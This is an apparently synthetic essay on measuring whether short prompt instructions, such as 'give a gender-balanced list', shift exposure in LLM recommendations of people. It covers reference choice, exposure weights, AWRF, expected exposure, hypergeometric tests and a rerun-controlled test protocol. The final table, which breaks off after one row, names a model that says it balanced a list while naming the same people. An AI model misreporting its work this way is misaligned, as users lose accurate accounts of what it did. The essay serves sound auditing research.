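# Measuring whether short instructions change whom language models recommend

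## How language models recommend people and where an instruction enters

People ask large language models, which write text by predicting what is likely to come next, whom to invite, hire, cite or read. Suppose an organiser types "Suggest ten speakers for a physics conference" and emails the people the model names, starting from the top of the list. The first person has a better chance of being invited than the tenth, and the physicist who would have come eleventh has no chance.

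If the list looks lopsided, the simplest remedy is to add a line to the request, such as "give a gender-balanced list". An instruction here means a sentence or short passage added to a model's prompt to change whom or what it recommends, with everything else unchanged. The organiser may then get five women instead of one, but they may be the same five famous women every other organiser gets, they may fill places six to ten, or one of them may not exist. Exposure is the attention a person can expect from their place in a ranked list. The question is whether the instruction moves exposure to people who would otherwise have had less of it, or only changes how the answer looks.

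### Naming from memory and choosing from a pool

The organiser can put the request in two ways. In open-ended naming, the organiser supplies no candidates, and the model lists people from what it learned in training. In fixed-pool selection, the organiser pastes in candidates, such as forty people who submitted abstracts, and the model chooses from them or ranks them. The survey *Rethinking Fairness in LLM-Based Recommender Systems* (Ma, Chen and colleagues, 2026) makes much the same distinction between models that generate recommendations and models that re-rank candidates from an earlier stage.

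When a language model names physicists from memory, it continues the text of the request, and the most likely names are those that often appeared near phrases like "leading physicist" in its training data. Adding "include women" changes the text being continued, which makes other names more likely. An instruction can in principle bring up anyone who appeared in the training data. But as a request moves towards people about whom the model learned little, the model can more easily produce a plausible invented name than a real one.

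Barolo, Valentin and colleagues (2025), in *Whose Name Comes Up?*, asked models for physicists at different career stages and looked the names up in the records of the American Physical Society (APS). Four models gave usable answers for both senior and early-career physicists, and all four had a lower share of names with a match, called factuality, for the early-career group. For Llama 3 70B, factuality fell from 92 per cent for senior physicists to 10 per cent for early-career ones; for Llama 3.1 70B, it fell only from 87 to 77 per cent. Some of the unmatched names may belong to real people outside the database. Still, factuality is worth checking whenever an instruction steers a model away from famous people.

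When a model chooses from a fixed pool of candidates, an instruction can change only who is chosen and in what order. If four of the forty candidates are women, no wording can produce a valid list of ten with five women on it. Whoever assembled the pool has already made much of the decision. A fixed pool does make measurement easier, because everyone who could have been chosen is known, so the pool's group shares can serve as the reference distribution for judging a list. When a model recommends names from memory, the researcher has to choose a reference from outside, and the results depend heavily on that choice.

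Models that search the web fall in between, because the search assembles a pool of candidates that the user never sees. In *Who Gets Named*, Żatuchin (2026) sent 120 buyers' questions, such as "Who's the best real estate agent in Warsaw?", to four searching models, five times each. The author is affiliated with Rankfor.AI, a company with an interest in AI visibility. Only 25.8 per cent of the 2,400 answers named an individual, ranging from 9.3 per cent for Gemini 3.6 Flash to 38.0 per cent for Grok 4.5. These figures are lower bounds, because the detection rule missed more than a third of the known names it should have caught. Answers that named someone cited that person's own website and trade portals somewhat more often than other answers did. An instruction to a searching model might therefore affect whether it names anyone, which pages it finds, or whom it chooses from those pages, and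 you cannot tell which from the final list alone.

### Five kinds of instruction

The lines that people add to such requests differ in what they ask for. Five kinds matter here, each with an example for the conference organiser:

- Do not discriminate: "Do not favour any group when you choose the speakers."
- Be diverse: "Make the list diverse."
- Meet a stated group target: "Name five women and five men."
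- Prefer less prominent people: "Choose physicists with fewer than 1,000 citations."
- Pursue a different objective: "Choose the speakers whose talks would be most informative."

An instruction not to discriminate sets no target, so a model can return the same list it would have returned anyway without visibly breaking the rule. "Make the list diverse" does call for a change but doesn't specify in what respect, and ten men from ten countries would satisfy one reading of it. A group target, such as five women, is the easiest to check because it only requires counting. The count doesn't show where the women were ranked or which women were chosen.

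Asking for less prominent people targets the concentration of attention directly, without mentioning demographic groups. As a side effect, it may also change each group's share of the recommendations if the less cited people in a field differ in make-up from the most cited. *Whose Name Comes Up?* (Espín-Noboa and Méndez, 2026), a benchmark of 22 models, includes diversity requests, group constraints and citation limits of this kind among its tests.

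An instruction can also change the ranking objective without mentioning groups or fame. Such an instruction is easy to overlook as a fairness instruction because nobody writes it as one. In *Polarization by Default*, for example, Pagan, Barrie and colleagues (2026) had models pick the top 10 of 100 social media posts under six one-line headers. One read only "Rank these posts", while others specified posts that were popular, informative or likely to start a debate. The rest of the prompt stayed the same, so differences in the results can be attributed to the header.

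Pagan, Törnberg and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Recommenders Produce Demographic Inequality Through Content Preferences*, then repeated the design with 1,000 authors who had reported their gender, age and other characteristics in a survey. Even when the models saw only the text of the posts, asking for controversial ones produced a skew of 11.5 percentage points towards male authors, although no header mentioned men. Asking for popular posts produced almost no skew. The models favoured certain kinds of post, and demographic groups differed in how often they wrote each kind. For example, news and social concerns made up 15.3 per cent of the posts by authors aged 18 to 24 and 48.7 per cent of those by authors aged 65 and over. An instruction forbidding discrimination would have given the models little information to act on in that setting, since the prompt did not identify who had written each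 post.

### Fairness to the speakers and fairness to the organiser

Ma and colleagues distinguish item-side fairness, where the things or people recommended receive a fair share of exposure, from user-side fairness, where different groups of users receive equally good recommendations. *Polarization by Default* uses the corresponding terms producer and consumer fairness. For the conference, item-side fairness concerns the physicists who might be invited, and user-side fairness concerns whether an organiser in Lagos gets as useful a list as one in Boston.

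A model can treat organisers fairly without treating potential speakers fairly, and vice versa. If it recommends the same ten excellent speakers to every organiser, no organiser has grounds for complaint, but those ten people get all the invitations. An instruction that spreads invitations widely may leave some organisers with speakers who don't suit their meeting. A phrase like "do not discriminate" doesn't specify which group to protect, so researchers have to state whose treatment they measured.

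Social bias is also harder to study on the side of the people recommended. In their table of existing research, Ma and colleagues describe social bias on the item side as "Rarely studied explicitly". They say this is because researchers seldom know the protected characteristics of the people or providers behind the items. Audits of scholar recommendations usually guess gender and ethnicity from names instead.

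### Who comes up when nobody adds a line

Measuring an instruction's effect requires knowing what the model does without it. Two audits from the winter of 2024–25 seem to have opposite findings on this.

Barolo and colleagues tested six open-weight models: four from the Llama 3 and 3.1 families, Gemma 2 9B and Mixtral 8x7B. They queried the models three times a day for 31 days. Some requests were for the 5 or 100 most influential experts in physics. Others specified a subfield, decade or career stage, or were for scientists resembling a given person. They compared the recommendations with all 468,090 people who had published in American Physical Society (APS) journals between 1893 and 2020.

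On average, the models recommended men and women in roughly the same proportions as the APS population, with men somewhat over-represented. But when asked for the top five, four of the six models named only men. All six under-represented people with Asian names, the largest group in the database, and over-represented people with White names. Scholars based in the United States make up 30 per cent of the APS population but received more than half of the recommendations in every task. The paper is inconsistent about Latino and Black names, so it would be unwise to rely on those results. The main text reports that most models slightly over-represented them, while a caption in the appendix describes them as consistently under-represented.

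The models also strongly favoured well-known physicists. Physicists on the top-five lists were, on average, at the 91st percentile of APS authors for citations, and those on the top-100 lists were at the 84th. Nearly half of Gemma's recommendations were Nobel laureates, compared with about 3 in 10,000 in a random draw from the academic population. This is partly because the prompt asked for the "most influential" experts, who would be expected to have above-average citation counts. The skew by country is harder to explain this way, unless influence in physics really is so concentrated in one country.

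In *Who Gets Recommended?*, Tian, Liu and colleagues (2025) asked GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 and the Chinese model GLM-4 for 50 "real scholars" in each of four fields (machine learning, deep learning, reinforcement learning and natural language processing), each with one famous paper. They repeated the request three times, at different hours. Chi-square tests, which check whether two sets of counts differ by more than chance would explain, showed no significant departure from the reference in gender, race or the development level of the scholars' countries. Men dominated both the models' lists and the reference. All three models named slightly more scholars from developing countries than the reference contained, but the differences were not significant.

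Much of the conflict comes from the choice of reference group. Tian and colleagues compared the models with 50 important scholars per field, chosen by sorting on citations and then screening by hand. The APS population instead counts a student with a single paper the same as a laureate. Suppose women are 20 per cent of a field and 10 per cent of its most cited scholars, and a model names ten people, one of them a woman. The list matches women's share of the most cited scholars but has half as many women as their share of the field would imply. Both calculations are correct, but the first tests whether the model distorts the existing elite, while the second tests whether it reaches beyond that elite.

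The effect also appears in the paper by Tian and colleagues. They rejected the hypothesis that models tend to recommend highly cited papers, because the recommended papers had fewer citations on average than the reference papers. But citation counts were one of the criteria for selecting the reference papers, so a model's recommendations could hardly have averaged more. Elsewhere they write that the models do prefer highly cited work. The gender result has the same problem, because if men are over-represented among the most cited, a comparison with the most cited will not detect a model that copies the pattern.

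The task also affects whom models recommend. A list of five names has less room than a list of fifty, and the all-male lists in the physics audit came from the requests for five. Four of the six models named a higher share of women in physics education research, where women are 32 per cent of authors, than in condensed matter, where they are 14 per cent. *Whose Name Comes Up?* (Sanchez-Guzman, Eberhard and colleagues, 2026) later audited 43 models across six disciplines. Parity, the closeness of a list's group shares to the reference, depended mainly on the field, the seniority requested and the length of the list. Diversity depended mainly on the location given in the prompt. Prompts set in Japan, for example, drew factually accurate but homogeneous lists. This suggests that audits of physics and artificial intelligence could disagree without either being wrong.

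The finding of no difference is also statistically the weaker of the two. With 50 names on each side, a list with 45 men and a list with 40 do not differ significantly (p is about 0.16), so a gap of ten percentage points within one field could easily be missed. The race labels were also unreliable. When Tian and colleagues checked them against two other classifiers, one agreed tolerably and the other poorly. I therefore take their result to show only that there were no large distortions relative to an elite list, which does not rule out bias.

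One audit also tested freely downloadable models and the other tested commercial ones, and neither study can separate the effect of this difference from the effects of field and reference.

Anyone who tests an instruction faces the same choice of reference. In the invented field above, an instruction that raises the number of women on the list from one to five makes women half of the list, compared with 20 per cent of the field and 10 per cent of the most cited. Whether that counts as a correction or an excess depends on the reference, so the tester should choose the reference before looking at the lists.

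## How ranking research measures exposure

Suppose the organiser's first request returns ten physicists, with women in fifth and ninth place. The organiser adds "give a gender-balanced list", and the number of women doubles to four, in places seven to ten. But the organiser emails people in order from the top, so if the first six accept and fill the programme, none of the four women will be invited. Measuring how the instruction changed women's exposure therefore requires a count that gives less weight to lower places.

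### A weight for each place

Researchers who study search engines and recommender systems use such a count. They give each place a position weight, which estimates how much attention readers pay to it. The most common choice is

w(r) = 1 / log₂(r + 1)

where r is the rank. The same weight appears in nDCG, a standard score of how well a ranking places relevant items near the top. On a list of ten, the weights add up to 4.54.

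| Rank | Weight | Share of the list's exposure |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.000 | 22.0% |
| 2 | 0.631 | 13.9% |
| 3 | 0.500 | 11.0% |
| 4 | 0.431 | 9.5% |
| 5 | 0.387 | 8.5% |
| 6 | 0.356 | 7.8% |
| 7 | 0.333 | 7.3% |
| 8 | 0.315 | 6.9% |
| 9 | 0.301 | 6.6% |
| 10 | 0.289 | 6.4% |

A group's exposure is the sum of the weights of the places its members hold, and its exposure share is that sum divided by the list's total weight. *Co-designing for Compliance* (He, Baranowska and colleagues, 2026) uses the same ratio to monitor a European recruitment platform. In the organiser's original list, women are 20 per cent of the names but have 15.1 per cent of the exposure, or (0.387 + 0.301) / 4.544. After the instruction, they are 40 per cent of the names and have 27.3 per cent of the exposure.

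If the model had put the same four women in places 2, 4, 7 and 9, they would have had 37.3 per cent of the exposure. Both lists contain the same ten names, so the ten-point difference comes entirely from the order. The rest of this section calls the three lists the original list (women at 5 and 9), the instructed list (7 to 10) and the mixed list (2, 4, 7 and 9).

The logarithmic weight is a convention. As Zehlike, Yang and Stoyanovich (2022) note in *Fairness in Ranking*, even the base of the logarithm is open to choice, though it cancels out of an exposure share. Sapiezynski, Zeng and colleagues (2019), in *Quantifying the Impact of User Attention on Fair Group Representation in Ranked Lists*, object that the weight falls too slowly. On a list of 100 results, it gives the last eight together more attention than the first. They prefer a geometric weight, which assumes that the reader stops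 after each name with a fixed probability γ:

w(r) = γ(1 − γ)^(r − 1)

They also suggest that people read very short lists whole, which would make every place equal. The choice matters a great deal for the organiser's lists:

| Women's exposure share under | Original list | Instructed list | Mixed list |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal weights | 20.0% | 40.0% | 40.0% |
| 1 / log₂(r + 1) | 15.1% | 27.3% | 37.3% |
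| Geometric, γ = 0.1 | 16.7% | 28.1% | 39.8% |
| Geometric, γ = 0.3 | 9.2% | 9.2% | 37.6% |
| Geometric, γ = 0.5 | 3.3% | 1.5% | 32.3% |

For an organiser who reads patiently, the instruction nearly doubles women's exposure. For one who has a 50 per cent chance of stopping after each name, the instruction cuts women's exposure by more than half, because the first woman has moved from fifth place to seventh. Women's exposure stays the same when the chance of stopping is about 30 per cent.

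Sapiezynski and colleagues found a similar effect in real data, using 672 lists of 100 profiles collected from a dating service by repeating one query. White profiles took first place in 54 per cent of the lists, against an average share of 48 per cent, while Black profiles did better in the other high places. More lists under-exposed Black users than over-exposed them when the weight given to each position fell steeply down the list, but the opposite was true when it fell somewhat less steeply. The paper presents this as a demonstration, not an audit of the service.

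Researchers can measure the weights instead of assuming them. Singh and Joachims (2019), in *Policy Learning for Fairness in Ranking*, mention eye-tracking and experiments that swap results between positions. Sapiezynski and colleagues cite an estimate that the first result on Google gets about 30 per cent of clicks. That figure may not apply to a chatbot's answer, since someone who asked for ten names may well read all ten.

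Without such measurements, it is sensible to try several weights. Sapiezynski and colleagues do this in their test, calling a list unfair only if no plausible weight brings the group's exposure close enough to the reference. The test is lenient because a list needs only one favourable weight to pass. In 412 result lists from a résumé search engine, about 92 per cent passed at their stricter threshold and all passed at a looser one.

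### Equal exposure, or exposure according to merit

An exposure share doesn't say what share a group ought to have. Singh and Joachims (2018), in *Fairness of Exposure in Rankings*, set out two standards that later work has relied on. One is that the average member of each group should get the same exposure:

Exposure(G) = (1 / |G|) × (sum of w(r) over the members of G)

Exposure(women) = Exposure(men)

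where |G| is the number of people in the group. Their example has six applicants for a software job, three men with relevance of 0.80, 0.79 and 0.78 and three women with 0.77, 0.76 and 0.75. Here relevance means the proportion of employers who would find the applicant suitable. Sorting by relevance puts the men in the top three places. The average man then gets exposure of 0.71 and the average woman 0.39, which is 45 per cent less, for a difference in relevance of 0.03. (The paper's text says 30 per cent, but its formula gives 45.)

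In that example every applicant has a place in the ranking. When a model picks ten people from forty, thirty have none, and the result depends on whether the average includes them. Suppose twelve of the forty people who submitted abstracts are women. If the average covers only the people on the list, the ratio of women's average exposure to men's falls from 0.71 in the original list to 0.56 in the instructed one. If the average covers the whole pool, as it does in *Properties of Group Fairness Metrics for Rankings* (Schumacher, Sikdar and colleagues, 2023), the ratio rises from 0.42 to 0.87.

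The average over the list shows whether the women the model chose ranked as high as the men. The average over the pool also counts the people the model left out, who have zero exposure. The pool average is usually better for judging an instruction, because people who drop off the list lose all their exposure.

Equal average exposure ignores how suitable the candidates are. Singh and Joachims point out that if the three women's relevance were 0.03, 0.02 and 0.01, the standard would demand the same ranking as before, with unsuitable people in about every other place. Their other standard therefore ties exposure to merit:

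Exposure(women) / Merit(women) = Exposure(men) / Merit(men)

where merit is the group's average relevance. *Equity of Attention* (2018) applies the same principle to individuals, and *The Role of Relevance in Fair Ranking* (2023) studies a whole family of metrics that allocate exposure in proportion to relevance.

The difficulty is defining merit. Suppose the ten people on the instructed list are the only candidates, and each man has 2,000 citations and each woman 1,000. If all ten have equal merit, the list gives women too little exposure, because the average woman gets 0.56 times as much as the average man. If citations measure merit, women get 1.12 times as much exposure per citation as men, so the list favours them. If merit is the square root of citations, on the reasoning that a physicist's second thousand citations are weaker evidence of merit than the first, women get 0.80 times as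 much exposure per unit of merit, which is again too little. Singh and Joachims's 2019 paper lists relevance, its square and its square root as possible definitions of merit, with the choice depending on the application.

Exact proportionality can also be impossible. If one candidate has relevance 1 and everyone else has almost none, the others still have to be ranked, and even last place gives them more exposure than they merit. The 2019 paper deals with this by penalising a ranking only when the group with more merit gets more exposure per unit of merit than the other group. The measure therefore can't detect when the higher-merit group gets too little exposure for its merit.

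### AWRF and the choice of reference

Merit scores are often unavailable, particularly when a model names people from memory. Attention-weighted rank fairness, or AWRF, needs only a reference distribution. Raj and Ekstrand (2020), in *Comparing Fair Ranking Metrics*, gave this name to the comparison that Sapiezynski and colleagues had introduced:

AWRF = Δ(exposure shares, reference shares)

Δ is any measure of the distance between two distributions, the simplest being subtraction. If the pool is the reference, AWRF is zero exactly when the average woman and the average man in the pool get equal exposure, so Singh and Joachims's equal-exposure standard is a special case of AWRF.

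Suppose women are 20 per cent of the field, 30 per cent of people who submitted abstracts and 40 per cent of new doctorate recipients. The table shows women's share of exposure minus each of these reference shares, in percentage points.

| Reference share of women | Original list | Instructed list | Mixed list |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% (the field) | −4.9 | +7.3 | +17.3 |
| 30% (submitted abstracts) | −14.9 | −2.7 | +7.3 |
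| 40% (new doctorates) | −24.9 | −12.7 | −2.7 |
| 50% (equal split) | −34.9 | −22.7 | −12.7 |

The original list is closest to the field, the instructed list is closest to the submitted abstracts, and the mixed list is closest to both the new doctorates and the equal split. Because the closest list depends on the reference, the researcher has to choose the reference in advance.

It is sometimes easy to find an outside figure to compare exposure against. For a search for certified nurses, Sapiezynski and colleagues suggest the national ratio, about 9.5 women to each man. No such figure exists for Android developers in Greenville, Alabama, with three years' experience, so they use the make-up of the results themselves. On that basis, women fall 4.9 points short in the original list and 12.7 points short in the instructed one. However, a list of ten men would pass perfectly, because this comparison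 tests only the order of the results.

AWRF's limitations depend partly on the choice of Δ. Schumacher and colleagues use a version based on the Jensen-Shannon divergence, a distance between probability distributions that also works with more than two groups. They subtract it from 1, so 1 is the best score. Both the original and the instructed list score above 0.99 against the 20 per cent reference, even though women are under-exposed in one and over-exposed in the other. For two groups, plain subtraction is easier to read and shows whether a group is under-exposed or over-exposed. No version of AWRF measures how good the people on the list are or takes into account which women are on it.

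### Two measures for shortlists

If everyone on a shortlist gets an interview, the order within it may not matter. He and colleagues recommend Skew@k for this case:

Skew@k = (group's share of the top k places) − (group's share of the pool)

With the pool of forty, Skew@10 is −10 points for the original list and +10 for both the instructed and the mixed list. It can't distinguish those two because it ignores order within the top ten. Skew@5 is −10 points for the original list, −30 for the instructed list, which has no women in the top five, and +10 for the mixed list. The instruction therefore over-corrected when measured over the top ten but made things worse when measured over the top five. The cut-off has to match the number of speakers the organiser will invite, so k is 5 if there is money for five.

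Where higher places carry more weight, He and colleagues suggest the discounted representation difference:

DRD@k = (sum of w(r) for the group) − (sum of w(r) for everyone else), over the top k places

DRD@10 is −3.17 for the original list, −2.07 for the instructed list and −1.15 for the mixed list. This is the same order that exposure share gives, but DRD has no reference distribution. It reaches zero only when the group has half of all exposure, so if women are 20 per cent of a field, a proportional list still gets a strongly negative score. Its size also grows with k, so lists of different lengths are hard to compare.

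### Exposure over repeated answers

Someone has to be first. If all ten physicists are equally good, any fixed order still gives the first three and a half times as much exposure as the tenth. Diaz, Mitra and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluating Stochastic Rankings with Expected Exposure*, therefore look at the average over many answers to the same request. A person's expected exposure is

ε(d) = sum over all rankings σ of P(σ) × w(rank of d in σ)

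where P(σ) is the probability that the system returns ranking σ. They propose that people of equal relevance should have equal expected exposure. No single fixed ranking can meet this standard when two people are equally relevant and lower places get less attention.

To measure how far a system is from the standard, they define a target exposure ε* for each person. It is what the person would get if the system chose at random among all the orders that put more relevant people first. The loss is the sum of squared differences:

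loss = Σ(ε − ε*)² = Σε² − 2Σεε* + Σε*²

The first term grows as exposure concentrates on a few people. The middle term grows as more exposure goes to relevant people, and the last term is constant for a given request. Randomly shuffling everyone in the pool minimises concentration but wastes exposure on irrelevant people.

If ten physicists are equally relevant and exposure is weighted logarithmically by rank, each has a target exposure of 0.454. A model that always returns them in the same order has a loss of 0.43. The loss falls to 0.10 if the model returns that order half the time and the reverse order the other half, and it would be zero if the model shuffled the names randomly each time.

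This approach suits language models, which usually choose words partly at random and so can answer the same request with different lists. A researcher can repeat the request and average each person's weights, counting zero whenever the person doesn't appear. A physicist who comes third in half the answers and is missing from the rest has an expected exposure of 0.25. In the dating data, combining several lists often gave a fair total even when each list was unfair, although more lists were needed when the weights fell more steeply with rank.

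Expected exposure requires someone to decide who counts as relevant. If the researcher counts only the ten people already on the list, shuffling them gives a perfect score, even though the physicist who would have come eleventh still gets no exposure. The average also assumes that many organisers ask, whereas an organiser who asks once gets a single list with one person in first place.

### Could the count be chance?

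Two women among ten names looks low when women are 30 per cent of the pool, but a lottery would often produce that result. Cartier van Dissel, Martin-Gutierrez and colleagues (2025), in *hyperFA\*IR*, provide a test for this situation, and their running example is also a conference with more applicants than places. If a model picks k people from a pool of n, of whom m are women, and gender plays no part, the number of women Y follows the hypergeometric distribution:

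P(Y ≤ y) = sum from j = 0 to y of C(m, j) × C(n − m, k − j) / C(n, k)

If 10 places were filled at random from 40 candidates, 12 of them women, two women or fewer would be chosen 36 per cent of the time and four or more 34 per cent of the time, so neither the original nor the instructed count is surprising. At the 10 per cent significance level that the paper uses, only an all-male list would fail. Its probability is 1.5 per cent, while the probability of one woman or fewer is 11 per cent.

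An older test, FA\*IR, uses the binomial distribution, which treats each pick as if the previous person had gone back into the pool. It gives 38 per cent instead of 36 for the original list. The gap widens once the list includes more than about a tenth of the pool, and it can change the test's result. In one university cohort, women were over-represented through most of a ranking by grades. The hypergeometric version gave this a probability of 1.68 per cent and flagged it, but the binomial version did not flag it.

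The count ignores order, so the authors also test every prefix of the ranking (the first name, the first two names and so on). More tests create more chances of a false alarm, so they simulate random rankings and tighten the threshold for each test until the chance of any false alarm is at most 10 per cent. In their example with 100 candidates, the threshold falls to 1.59 per cent.

The prefix test gives a different answer from the count on the organiser's lists. The instructed list has no women in its first six places, which happens in 9.8 per cent of random draws. With this small pool and short list, the correction leaves the overall figure at 9.8 per cent, so the list fails at the 10 per cent level but would pass at 5 per cent. The original list passes even though it has half as many women.

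The test handles two groups and needs a pool of known size, so it works when a model selects from a fixed pool but not when it names people from memory. It also assumes that merit doesn't differ between the groups. With only ten names, passing the test is weak evidence of fairness, since a fairly strong bias could produce the same counts. Repeating the request gives more lists, but the same people tend to recur, so treating the lists as independent draws overstates the evidence.

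### When the metrics disagree

Here are the measures side by side for the pool of forty:

| Measure | Original list | Instructed list | Mixed list |
|---|---|---|---|
| Women's share of names | 20% | 40% | 40% |
| Women's exposure share | 15.1% | 27.3% | 37.3% |
| Average exposure, women ÷ men, people on the list | 0.71 | 0.56 | 0.89 |
| Average exposure, women ÷ men, whole pool | 0.42 | 0.87 | 1.39 |
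| AWRF by subtraction, in points | −14.9 | −2.7 | +7.3 |
| Skew@5, in points | −10 | −30 | +10 |
| Skew@10, in points | −10 | +10 | +10 |
| DRD@10 | −3.17 | −2.07 | −1.15 |

Most rows show women gaining from the instruction, but the average over people on the list and Skew@5 show them losing. Every row is correct, so a paper that reported only one could support either conclusion, depending on the row.

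Raj and Ekstrand found the same problem when they applied a set of fairness metrics to search systems from two years of a research competition on ranking scholarly papers, and to four book recommenders. The metrics often ranked the systems in different orders, and pairs of metrics that agreed on one dataset often disagreed on another. The most consistent pair was expected exposure loss and AWRF with an equal split as the reference. They recommend AWRF for single rankings because it allows several groups, uncertain group membership and a choice of weights and references. Because of that flexibility, two AWRF scores are comparable only if the researchers made the same choices.

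Schumacher and colleagues checked eleven metrics against thirteen properties that a good metric might have, such as showing which group is at a disadvantage. Most metrics had only a few of these properties. The metrics did better when a system ranks a small part of a large population, as when a model names ten physicists, than when it ranks everyone.

Short lists cause problems for some exposure metrics. Any ratio of women's to men's exposure becomes infinite if the list has no men. One family of metrics compares group shares in the top 10, 20, 30 and so on. On a list of ten, it makes only one comparison, which covers the whole list and so doesn't depend on the order.

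### Merit scores that carry the bias

Any errors in merit scores carry over into a fairness standard based on them. Singh and Joachims concede in a footnote that the men's small advantage in their job example could come from 3 per cent of employers being biased against women. In that case, making exposure proportional to the scores would build the employers' bias into the standard. Citations raise a similar worry for the conference, because people can cite only work they have come across, so citation counts partly reflect past exposure.

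He and colleagues faced this problem on a job-matching platform. To check whether equally qualified candidates have equal chances, the platform would need to know who is qualified for each of thousands of jobs. Judging that by hand isn't feasible, and using the platform's own matching scores risks building any bias in those scores into the definition of "qualified".

The survey *Fairness in Information Access Systems* (2021) distinguishes metrics that compare exposure with relevance from one that compares exposure with the relevance the system predicts. If a language model both scores the physicists and ranks them, the second kind of metric shows only whether the ranking is consistent with the model's own scores. Raj and Ekstrand suggest using measures that ignore merit, such as AWRF, as a check, since a large gap between groups may point to a fault in the relevance data. Researchers can't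 tell from the gap alone whether the scores are biased or the groups really differ, so it helps to report results both with and without merit.

### Group labels guessed from names

Every calculation so far depends on knowing who is a woman, but gender labels are often guesses based on names or photographs. In the dating study, the labels that software assigned to photographs differed from people's stated gender in 8 to 13 per cent of cases, depending on the race the software had assigned them.

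Mislabelling a person's gender changes the exposure share more when that person is ranked higher. Women's exposure share in the instructed list is 27.3 per cent. It falls to 19.9 per cent if the woman in seventh place is mislabelled as a man, and rises to 49.3 per cent if the man in first place is mislabelled as a woman. On a list of ten, one such error can change the share more than the instruction does.

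Errors in group labels also undermine attempts to correct a ranking. In *Fair Ranking with Noisy Protected Attributes*, Mehrotra and Vishnoi (2022) assigned each item in an artificial dataset to its most likely group, then ran existing algorithms designed to represent the groups equally. Representation in the resulting rankings was far from equal. The paper also cites earlier work in which a "fair" re-ranking based on inferred labels disadvantaged a previously unharmed group.

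When a name's group is uncertain, it is better to split the place's weight between groups by probability than to assign it all to one. If a classifier gives the person in seventh place a 60 per cent chance of being a woman, 60 per cent of that place's weight goes to women, and women's exposure share is 24.3 per cent. Sapiezynski and colleagues used this method on the résumé data. An earlier analysis of the same data had dropped everyone whose probability of being male lay between 0.2 and 0.8, which removed 8 per cent of candidates. Dropping people is especially risky when the ambiguous names come mostly from one country, because the measurement then leaves out many of the people from that country.

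Probabilities help only if they are accurate for the people on the list, and errors that always run in one direction don't average out over repeated answers. Asking people directly avoids the guessing, but some may not answer. He and colleagues warn that members of a minority may be less willing to disclose their group, and that no statistical correction can fully fix this without further assumptions. Where they can't justify such assumptions, they suggest reporting a range, calculated by assigning the missing people first to one group and then to the other.

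## Telling redistribution from a cosmetic change

The organiser asks for ten physicists, then repeats the request with the instruction "give a gender-balanced list" and gets three new names. The instruction may have caused the change, but three new names might also have appeared if the organiser had sent the first request twice.

### Names change without an instruction

Busch-Geertsema, Selby and Vollmer (2026), in *Ask Again*, put 200 questions to the public websites of ChatGPT, Gemini and Perplexity. They sent each question 50 times per engine and country without changing a word, then compared the answers in pairs. Their measure of agreement was the Jaccard index, which divides the number of items that appear on both lists by the number of different items on the two lists together:

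J(A, B) = |A ∩ B| / |A ∪ B|

The average was 0.60. For two lists of ten, that means about 7.5 names in common, so an organiser could expect two or three new names just from asking again. Two answers to the same question also put a different item first 32 per cent of the time, and sometimes the two lists contained exactly the same items.

These questions covered topics such as products, health and science, not whom to invite. Some systems also vary much more. *Self-Consistency of Entity Sets and Citations in a Deep Research System* (2026) reports on ten runs of one prompt through a system that writes long research reports. A typical pair of reports shared only about one named entity in eight. Researchers therefore need to measure chance variation for the model and request they are testing.

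### A test protocol

No single study gives a full protocol for testing whether an instruction redistributes exposure, so the one below combines precautions that researchers have taken separately.

1. Send the same request with and without the instruction, and keep everything else fixed, including the model, the length of the list and the output format. *Structured Output Collapses Answer Diversity Across 44 Language Models* (2026) used prompts such as "Name a city" and changed only the clause about format. As the title says, structured formats made the answers less varied. If the organiser's second request also asks for a table, the table could explain the change in names. It also helps to alternate the two versions, so that any change on the provider's side affects both.

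2. Send the request with a neutral line of about the same length, such as "give a clearly written list". Any extra line may change the names, so the instruction's own effect is the difference between its lists and the neutral line's lists. *Illusory Pattern Perception Drives Spurious Inference in Large Language Models* (2026) used this kind of control for a reminder meant to stop models from inferring false correlations. Both reminders changed the model's internal activity related to structure and instructions, but only the real one substantially increased activity related to analytical and causal reasoning.

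3. Use several wordings of the request and of the instruction. Jack, Lehman and colleagues (2026), in *Paraphrase Brittleness in Production Retrieval-Augmented Commercial Recommendation*, asked searching models from OpenAI and Anthropic for product recommendations. Reruns of the same prompt had an overlap of 0.50 to 0.61, but rewordings with the same meaning, such as "best CRM" and "top CRM", had an overlap of only 0.29. (CRM is software for managing customer relations.) The authors work for a company, Unusual, and studied brands, not people.

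4. If the model chooses from a supplied pool, shuffle the candidates before each run, and use the same set of orders with and without the instruction. Busch-Geertsema and colleagues cite earlier work in which reordering the documents given to a model changed its answers. If most of the women in the organiser's pool submitted their abstracts late and sit at the bottom of the list, a preference for early entries would look like a preference for men.

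5. Repeat every version often enough to see how much the names vary by chance. Three runs per request, as in the scholar audit by Tian and colleagues, are too few to show how often a given person appears.

The paraphrases are needed even when reruns are stable. *When Stability Fails* (2026) reports that three models gave perfectly stable answers to a repeated gene-selection prompt. But when researchers slightly reworded a different prompt, one model's two selections had an overlap of only 0.15.

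Jack and colleagues also tried rewordings that added a constraint, such as a country or a company size, and the overlap fell to about 0.14. An instruction to balance the list also adds a constraint, so a large turnover of names is unsurprising, and we can infer little from it about who gained.

To subtract chance variation, a researcher can compare the overlap between versions with the overlap between reruns:

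Δ = J(with the instruction, neutral line) − J(reruns of the same version)

A value near zero means the instruction changed the names no more than asking again would have. *Persona Conditioning of Brand Recommendations in Retrieval-Augmented Commercial Chat* (2026) uses the same subtraction to test whether describing the user changes which brands a model recommends. It compared sets of brands from five runs within a persona, but from ten runs across personas. Using equal numbers of runs is better because extra runs bring in more names, which by itself changes the overlap.

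### How many runs

The number of runs needed depends on the size of the shift the researcher wants to detect. If women's exposure share varies from list to list with a standard deviation of ten percentage points, detecting a five-point shift 80% of the time takes about 63 lists with the instruction and 63 with the neutral line.

Estimates for individuals are less precise. Jack and colleagues calculate that if a brand appears in about half of 30 answers, the true rate could be about 17 percentage points higher or lower. It can be even harder to tell which item is listed first most often. In data from Busch-Geertsema and colleagues, when the top two items were at most ten points apart in how often they came first, eight runs were enough to identify the leader only about half the time, and 25 runs about 60 per cent of the time.

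Repeating one request many times can't replace testing many different requests, because differences between individual questions accounted for about two thirds of the variation in stability. Topic, engine and country together accounted for less than 5 per cent. The study recommends testing an intervention on many prompts, each measured before and after. Questions written for the study also got more stable answers than questions from existing datasets, so a test that uses only invented requests may underestimate chance variation.

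### What the instruction may have changed

If the difference is larger than chance would explain, the next step is to classify it. The table orders changes from the most cosmetic to the widest redistribution.

| What changes | How to detect it | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Only the explanation | Names and ranks agree as well as they do between reruns | The model writes that it balanced the list, but names the same people |
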